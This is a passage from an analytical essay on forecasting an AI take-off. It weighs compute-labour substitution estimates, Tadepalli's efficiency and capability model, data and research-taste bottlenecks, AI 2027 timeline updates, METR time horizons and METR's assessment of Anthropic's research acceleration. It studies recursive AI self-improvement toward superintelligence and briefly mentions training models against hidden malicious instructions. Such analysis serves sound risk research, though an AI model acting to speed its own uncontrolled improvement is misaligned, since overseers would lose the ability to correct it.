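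This makes a large difference to forecasts. Chan and colleagues ignore limits on compute and data, and average estimates from three areas of AI research, which puts r at about 1.4. They calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 24% less time than the one before, and that progress would be ten times as fast within about 17 months. With the same estimates of how quickly ideas run out, but a σ of 1 and a weight of one-third on labour, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the one before, so progress would slow down.

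### Two estimates of σ

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes headcount, wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used for training.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, companies that want to keep costs down use more compute per employee. σ is the percentage change in compute per employee that results from a 1% change in the relative price. In the baseline model it is 2.58, well above 1, so compute and labour are strong substitutes.

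Their other model counts the near-frontier experiments a company can run instead of its calculations. Researchers may need to test ideas at close to the scale of the company's largest models, and those models keep growing, so the number of experiments depends on the company's research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

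Counting full-scale experiments instead of raw compute can reverse the answer. Suppose wages stay the same while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. A tenfold change in price has led to a hundredfold change in use, so σ is 2 (because 10² = 100). Now suppose the company's training runs have also grown 100-fold. A full-scale experiment needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. Yet the company can still run as many experiments per employee. A tenfold rise in the price of an experiment has had no effect on use, so σ is 0.

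Both models have some support. The baseline relies on better data. But adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the estimate greatly, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The frontier-experiment estimate has a serious weakness, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-scale experiments each company could run, so only headcount can respond when the price of an experiment rises, and their headcounts include operations staff as well as researchers. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training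 runs. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect σ, but one that changed over time could distort both estimates.

The baseline estimate isn't very secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but this one moves the estimate below the threshold. Neither model has been tested in conditions close to a software explosion. Compute per employee was rising in these data, but in an explosion it would fall, perhaps a thousandfold, as automated researchers multiplied on a fixed stock of chips.

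So the study is stronger evidence that the question matters than it is for either answer. Cunningham and colleagues call its findings inconclusive. They also doubt that anyone knows the right form for the production function, since the form depends on how AI systems differ from people and on how much extra intelligence helps research. They would prefer to measure directly how research responds to better AI and to keep measuring as conditions change.

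### Ways round a shortage of experiments

The most important way around the compute shortage is to learn about large models from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale are reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Researchers already extrapolate from very small scales, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve the extrapolations.

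Some discoveries would be easy to miss in small-scale experiments. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives large gains when training compute is high but relatively small gains when it is low. A company that tested it only at a small scale might have underrated it.

Extrapolation also helps more if it keeps improving. In the model of Whitfill and Wu, a one-off improvement raises the ceiling on research effort but doesn't remove it. If σ is near 0 and AI systems make small experiments twice as informative, effort can double but then stops rising. To sustain an acceleration, AI systems would have to make experiments more informative in every round of the loop.

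More efficient algorithms let researchers do more with the same compute, but they don't remove the compute bottleneck by themselves if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that the same improvement makes research and training more efficient in equal proportion, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same. Their other suggestions are to move to methods that need less compute and to look for algorithmic improvements that need no experiments. They don't estimate how much progress could come from either.

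### Efficiency and capability

Even with unlimited experiments, research could run short of particular kinds of labour. The simple growth model leaves this out because it is built on the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

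Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, instead divides AI research into tasks that can only partly replace one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. The company has a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. Multiplying efficiency by the stock of chips gives effective compute, which represents the size of the automated workforce.

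If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do become the bottleneck. The most that research output can rise, even with unlimited compute, is

ceiling = 1 / (share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula, σ measures how easily research tasks can substitute for one another. If σ is 0.5, AI that can do half the tasks can raise output at most fourfold, and AI that can do 90% of them can raise it at most 100-fold. Thorstad argues that speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes it at most ten times faster, which corresponds to the case where σ is 0.

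If only capability improves, AI can take on more kinds of tasks but has no more compute to do them with. The company's total output cannot exceed what its people and a fixed AI workforce can supply together.

Tadepalli's condition for an explosion is therefore that two returns are both above 1. The efficiency return is the number of times effective compute doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is r applied to the cost of running AI. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of effort. In the long run, the smaller return determines how growth behaves.

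He estimates the efficiency return at 1.07. By his weighted average of four estimates, the efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers has grown about 2.4-fold. A return of 1.07 is too close to the threshold to firmly support either side. If experiment compute counts as a research input, effort has grown faster, and the return falls to 0.8.

Tadepalli's estimate of the capability return is much higher, at 3.45. He bases it on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete and the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite. He infers that each time the length AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The 60% figure depends on only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. When he includes all tasks longer than one hour, it drops to about 30%, which would reduce the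 capability return to roughly 1.4. METR's tasks also may not represent the work of an AI company well, since they are scored automatically and need little outside context.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and the efficiency return was the smaller one in 80%. He warns against treating the 49% as a probability because the data are so poor. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is somewhat more reliable, because it depends only on which return is smaller. But the estimates of both returns rely on the same rough assumption that past trends describe what would happen in a largely automated company.

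### How the decisive variable can change

The smaller return determines what happens in the long run, but it may not be the one that matters at the start. Tadepalli's formula for research output, with σ set to 0.5, can be used to compare an early stage of automation with a late one. Output is 1 when people do everything.

| | Early: AI can do 50% of tasks, with 10 times the human workforce | Late: AI can do 95% of tasks, with 20 times the human workforce |
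|---|---|---|
| Research output | 3.6 | 21 |
| Output if effective compute doubles | 3.8 | 40 |
| Output if the human-only share of tasks halves | 8.4 | 21 |

In the early stage, doubling the automated workforce barely raises output, because human-only tasks limit it. Halving the share of those tasks more than doubles output. In the late stage, people already have enough time for the little work that only they can do, so reducing that work further makes no difference, but doubling the automated workforce nearly doubles output.

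Tadepalli's central estimates imply a shift in this direction, since the human-only share shrinks quickly while efficiency only just keeps up. Capability would then decide the outcome at first, and efficiency later. This complicates his suggestion that a government wanting to slow AI progress should concentrate on efficiency, because limiting efficiency would have little effect in the early stage shown in the table.

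The bottleneck could then shift again. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves experiments out of his model. Even if efficiency and capability both improved fast enough, progress would still stall once the automated researchers had more ideas than they could test, provided that labour and frontier-scale experiments are strong complements, as in the less optimistic model of Whitfill and Wu. Removing one bottleneck makes the next one matter more, so a forecaster who correctly identifies today's decisive variable may still be wrong about what stops or sustains the take-off.

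### Data and real-world feedback

New internet text for training AI systems is expected to run short after 2028. Chan and colleagues point out another threat to the supply of training data, which is that people may struggle to provide useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

The main alternative is for AI systems to learn from their own attempts. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model can produce many solutions, keep those that pass the check and train on them. Companies also build reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Such methods can work quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, mastered chess after four hours of training against itself.

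How much of a problem data will be therefore depends on the field, and Chan and colleagues conclude that the variation is substantial. AI research is favourable because an automated researcher can make a change, run a test and see whether the system has improved. In biology, progress may depend on laboratory work that is slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. These differences fit a take-off in which AI gets much better at AI research while its abilities in other fields lag behind.

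People interviewed in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* disagree about whether even AI research is that favourable. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues that running an AI company takes many skills that people learn only through experience, such as coordinating dozens of research projects or operating huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so a better learning algorithm would still lack the data to learn it.

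Reed considers what would happen if every employee of TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, wore a camera and narrated their work. He expects that it would take months to gather enough recordings, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that researchers would then need more time to work out how to learn from the data. Delays like these could stretch a take-off by several years. This is an argument for a slower take-off rather than for none, and it is strongest for chip production and management, since code and small experiments leave much better records.

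People who build training environments report a shortage too. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs supplies several leading AI developers, says the work depends heavily on human experts. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of these specialists is limited. He warns that if companies rush, "you'll just produce slop". McIntyre has direct experience of the problem, but he is describing present methods, which he accepts could change.

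Tom Davidson, whose work on returns to research features in the loop story, is more optimistic. He expects AI to find ways of learning from far fewer examples, since people already do. A teenager learns to drive in something like 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than the driverless-car company Waymo needed. An AI that could learn this efficiently might pick up law or medicine without starting from scratch. Money could also help, and Transformer reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

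The comparison with people proves that efficient learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would discover how to do it within months. Reed thinks they would be worst at finding fundamentally new approaches. It is also unclear whether skills learned in simulations would carry over to the physical world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need vast numbers of expert examples in every field. Sceptics also see a circular problem, because current models don't understand messy real situations well enough to generate realistic data about them.

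There is some evidence that data is not the limit on the software loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument, from a study of language models, that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of the same data. If that continues, the loop would ease the data shortage as it ran.

### Research taste

According to a post on the blog thezvi, recent discussions of AI timelines often treat research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth testing, as the main limiting factor. On this view, people remain necessary because they have better ideas than AI does, and once they no longer do, the rest of research will be automated.

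The evidence on how far AI falls short is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite studies where AI systems in some situations predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. But choosing between existing ideas is easier than coming up with a new direction, and these studies don't show whether AI can come up with one. AI also falls short in more ordinary ways. For example, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

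Research taste matters more than its share of working hours would suggest, because it can partly replace compute. If one experiment in five leads to an improvement, a researcher who could always pick the right one would get five times as many improvements from the same chips. After that, taste could help only by finding bigger improvements to test. This is one reason why taste and compute can't be assessed separately. An AI with superhuman taste might need far fewer experiments than one with poor taste, which would waste scarce compute on experiments that lead nowhere.

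Tadepalli acknowledges that his model handles superhuman research taste badly. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best people as merely more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by such taste.

The proposed solution to tasks that are hard to automate, such as those requiring research taste, is to automate them quickly enough that none delays the rest of the research for long. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and three economists in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion despite such tasks. They describe this as indirect evidence because it shows what could happen in principle. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much research depends on them.

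### Steps that take a fixed time

Some parts of research take the same amount of time however many researchers work on them. Suppose a project takes nine months of design and analysis followed by a three-month training run. With unlimited labour, the design and analysis might take almost no time, but the training run would still take three months, so the project would be at most four times as fast.

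Some problems have to be solved in sequence because each step depends on the previous result. Chan and colleagues warn that the standard growth models may fail for this reason when the workforce becomes extremely large. Economists have tested those models on growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be.

A shortage of compute puts a ceiling on research effort when σ is below 1. A minimum time per step, such as the minimum generation time that Ord considers, instead slows a take-off without necessarily stopping it.

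Companies can avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, for example with further training on particular skills. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much these steps constrain progress. They also say it is unclear how far either this approach or more efficient training can go.

Faster researchers would shorten only the thinking part of each development step. Ord describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI takes over the development of computer chips. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite by the end of year four. But if building and equipping factories takes one of the original two years and can't be sped up, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years,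 1.25 years and so on, approaching one year, so progress would end up only twice as fast as at the start.

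## Milestones and trend lines as the deciding quantity

Some forecasters try to date take-off by naming a capability milestone, picking a measured trend that leads towards it, and extending the trend until it gets there. They do this without first settling how strong the feedback loop is or which input will run short. The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI progress month by month, with AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. None of the authors had 2027 as their median forecast, and they argued only that it was plausible.

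### The milestones

The first milestone in AI 2027 is a superhuman coder, which does the coding work of a human AI researcher about 30 times as fast and at about a thirtieth of the cost. In the scenario, it arrives in March 2027 and speeds up the research that leads to the next system.

The group's later AI Futures Model defines milestones by what an AI company would choose to do. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and the group's later updates use three of them:

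- With an automated coder, the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), it would rather rely on AI alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

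Nobody can measure these preferences in advance, so the forecasters need another quantity that they can measure now, and a guess at the value it will have when the milestone is reached.

### From a time horizon to a date

They first chose the time horizon. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and works out the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A stricter version uses 80% success. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the 50% horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

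Suppose the milestone requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours, that is a 167-fold increase, or about 7.4 doublings. METR's January 2026 data give a doubling time of 89 days if the trend starts in 2024, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 196 days if it starts in 2019. At those rates, AI would reach that horizon in about 1.8, 2.6 or 4.0 years, which is late 2027, autumn 2028 or early 2030.

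The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the longest tasks in the suite took people only about 30 hours and the model solved some of the hardest ones. At 89 days per doubling, the working-year milestone is 2.1 years away if the low end is right and 1.2 years away if the high end is. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20 hours.

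METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had extrapolated a slower trend and expected week-long tasks some time in 2027. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours in about May 2028.

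None of this shows that a working year is the right requirement. One forecaster behind AI 2027 put the 80% horizon needed for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months of work, and another put it at 10 years. Going from the lower estimate to the higher takes more than six doublings, which would last a year and a half at the fastest of METR's three rates and over three years at the slowest.

### What a superexponential curve adds

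The original AI 2027 model gave about 40% probability to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The arguments for this curve were that going from week-long to year-long tasks may require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones, and that the trend had recently sped up. The model added the effect of AI on research separately.

Applied to the example above, the curve gives these results:

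| First doubling takes | 2,000 hours, constant doubling time | 2,000 hours, each doubling 10% shorter | Infinite horizon, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.8 years | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 131 days | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 196 days | 4.0 years | 2.9 years | 5.4 years |

On the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever the starting horizon. As a result, the horizon required for the milestone hardly affects its date. With a first doubling of 89 days, raising the requirement from 2,000 to 200,000 hours delays the milestone by less than 7 months on this curve, compared with 19 months if the doubling time is constant.

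A computational physicist who reviewed the model's code in 2025 made this property his central objection. With the original settings of a 15-minute horizon and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reached infinity after 45 months, and it would have done so even from a horizon of a nanosecond. The forecasters had also allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure. He then fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Because there were just 11 data points, he thought METR was right not to fit anything more elaborate than an ordinary exponential.

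When he ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. He also showed that a curve the team had shared with the public didn't come from the model.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, acknowledged several errors and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and they asked what better model people should base decisions on. A revised version added uncertainty to the 10% figure and made Lifland's estimates about two years later. The question about a better model is fair, since anyone who plans for the future relies on some forecast, but it isn't evidence for this particular curve.

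Later evidence on the curve's shape gives the superexponential argument little support. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 may therefore reflect progress through this easier range, and the longer tasks show no clear sign that doublings keep getting easier. The data can't show what happens with tasks that take weeks or months, where the superexponential argument matters most.

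### Grading AI 2027

The scenario made enough quantitative predictions for its authors to check its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each one, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. They estimated the overall pace at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% using data up to July 2026. Their original estimate would have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, but they consider that a worse measure.

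The predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the forecasters had predicted. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The boost that AI gives to software research was also behind their forecast, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting size.

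Whether time horizons have grown as fast as predicted depends on which curve counts as the prediction. In a LessWrong discussion started by tdo (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025), one commenter compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the published graph, which showed about four hours by the end of 2025, and took the gap as strong evidence against the forecasting model. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that progress was only 0.66 times as fast as on that graph, but the graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a typical path that their model actually produces for an AI 2027 pace.

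At 65% of the predicted pace, the take-off that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect compute and staff to grow more slowly, which moves the take-off to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75%, the simple calculation gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. But the graded predictions concern 2025, when AI contributes little to its own development in the scenario, so a scenario could be right about the pace of progress in such years and still be wrong about the acceleration that follows.

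### More than one anchor

The AI Futures Model uses the time horizon to set a compute target, rather than simply extending the horizon trend to a date. Each forecaster first decides what 80% horizon an automated coder would need. The model converts that horizon into the effective compute required, meaning training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms. It then simulates how quickly a company reaches that amount, including the help its researchers receive from AI.

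The conversion is sensitive to the shape of the curve. Suppose an automated coder is eight doublings away, and the first doubling requires tripling effective compute. If every later doubling also requires a tripling, the company needs about 6,600 times its current effective compute. If each doubling instead requires 10% less logarithmic growth than the one before, the company needs about 520 times its current effective compute.

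In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the time horizon was doubling faster. Based largely on measurements, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which would save 15 months over ten doublings. He also changed his judgement of what the measurements mean. Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

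By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had added two alternatives to time horizon: the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. They prefer uplift because they are less uncertain about what level of it corresponds to an automated coder.

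The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. The quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated coder arrives |
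|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |

The required uplift now matters less than the current uplift, on which the evidence conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, reported a fourfold gain. The estimated doubling time also relies heavily on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If staff exaggerated by a constant factor, the trend would be less affected than the level, but if they became more enthusiastic over time, the trend would be wrong.

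With Kokotajlo's settings, all three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Their agreement supports those dates less strongly than three separate forecasts would, because each anchor sets only the effective compute required, and the same model then calculates when a company will have it. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed that model to include the time needed to train a new system before software improvements take effect. This made very fast take-offs less likely, as Ord's argument about generation times would suggest.

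The forecasters still disagreed widely about the automated coder, even on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| August 2026 forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

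### The November revision

Three months later, all of the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected SAR, a more demanding milestone, in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65% and calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

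The largest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That would put the acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
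|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's boost to their work exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if a software explosion is possible | Some time in 2027 |
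| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The list is less diverse than it looks because several of the methods rely on measurements from Anthropic. An error in those measurements could affect many of the dates at once. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check the estimate.

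Under the last method, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 possible futures from the August model would pass the filter, and most of those would be futures in which everything moves fast. Selecting them makes sense if the model is sound and the 1.7 figure is right. But a result to which the model gave such a low probability is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast date moved later, because AI's contribution grew less abruptly in the futures that remained.

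The deciding quantity has also changed. A time horizon or coding uplift can help date an automated coder, but SAR also requires research taste, which is harder to measure. Some of METR's new tasks call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't rule out SAR in 2027, since AI abilities can change quickly, but research taste, the ability that matters most for SAR, is among those with the shortest record of measurement.

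Other forecasters expect later dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at not far below 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He would still be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, unless people slow development. Mother Jones describes a consensus, even among those most worried about extreme risks, that such risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

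### Benchmark tasks and real research

All of these extrapolations assume that success on measured tasks is evidence of success at an AI company's own work. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways. They are scored automatically, and Witkin lists other differences in *Against the METR graph*: the AI doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents, and few of the tasks involve scarce resources or severe penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong if the same models are also improving at real tasks.

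Estimated horizons can now be checked against company data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses figures on the research tasks that OpenAI and Google staff hand to AI to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure has already been adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario is more than 100 times too high.

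Forecasters had expected some gap. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the code might finish up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that the AI 2027 authors knew this, and requiring months or years of benchmark work partly allows for the gap. A constant gap of a factor of 33 would also delay the milestone by only about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each.

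Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a different impression. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

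Both can be true. Fitting the kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses to these four success rates gives the following rough estimates:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this estimate, OpenAI's agents got much better at tasks they used to fail, but hardly more reliable on short ones. The 80% row extends the curve well below the task lengths in the data, although its October value agrees with Naam's. The 50% row depends less on extrapolation and shows growth not much slower than METR's. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the apparent improvement could come from changes in which tasks researchers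 choose to delegate.

The forecast therefore depends on how much reliability the milestone requires. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with today's AI. Even 80% may be too low for an automated coder that works without engineers to catch its mistakes. A lower rate might be enough where results are easy to check, because a company can run several attempts and keep one that works. A single horizon also can't describe every type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

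### The step after the milestone

Reaching the milestone leads to a take-off only if research speeds up sharply afterwards. In an essay that the blog Noahpinion quotes at length, Dwarkesh Patel argues that it will. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went in about three years from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving, by his account, a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks the two are similar because AI research also rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and because researchers can check the results. In fields where AI can practise thousands of times and have its answers checked, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

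Patel then calculates what happens once AI matches the best human researchers. Current systems work at about ten times human speed, and automated researchers wouldn't stop for nights or weekends, so each would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. They could also build tens of thousands of times as many reinforcement learning environments as exist now, which would address the shortage of training data if quality kept up with quantity.

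A shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the effect. With equal weights on labour and compute, 50 times the labour raises research effort about 16-fold if σ (the elasticity of substitution) is 2, but only about twofold if σ is 0.5. Patel could still be right about a large acceleration, since automated researchers would also be more numerous and might choose better experiments. But his comparison with mathematics is weakest for experiments, because a proof takes relatively little effort to check, whereas the value of a new training method may become clear only after a large and expensive run.

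## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Patel's calculation is about automated researchers that don't exist yet, but AI already does a good deal of the work at AI companies. Measuring how much it speeds up their research requires establishing whether progress has become faster and, if so, whether AI caused the speedup. Surveys of how productive employees feel don't directly show either.

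### Productivity and acceleration

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times as fast. That half now takes 5 days and the rest still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days. A researcher who works only on the accelerated half could accurately report a tenfold speedup, although the whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would still take 50 days.

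Estimates of time saved can also overstate the benefit of AI. If a chart takes ten minutes to make with AI and a day without it, AI saves nearly a day only if someone would have made the chart anyway.

Progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a company hiring more people, buying more chips or finding a better training method. A total can also accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total accelerates because Anthropic makes up a growing share of it.

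AI could be helping even if the pace of progress is steady, because research tends to get harder and progress might have slowed down without AI. For this reason METR thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024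 and October 2025.

The measurement behind this conclusion uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. It reports several figures:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 |
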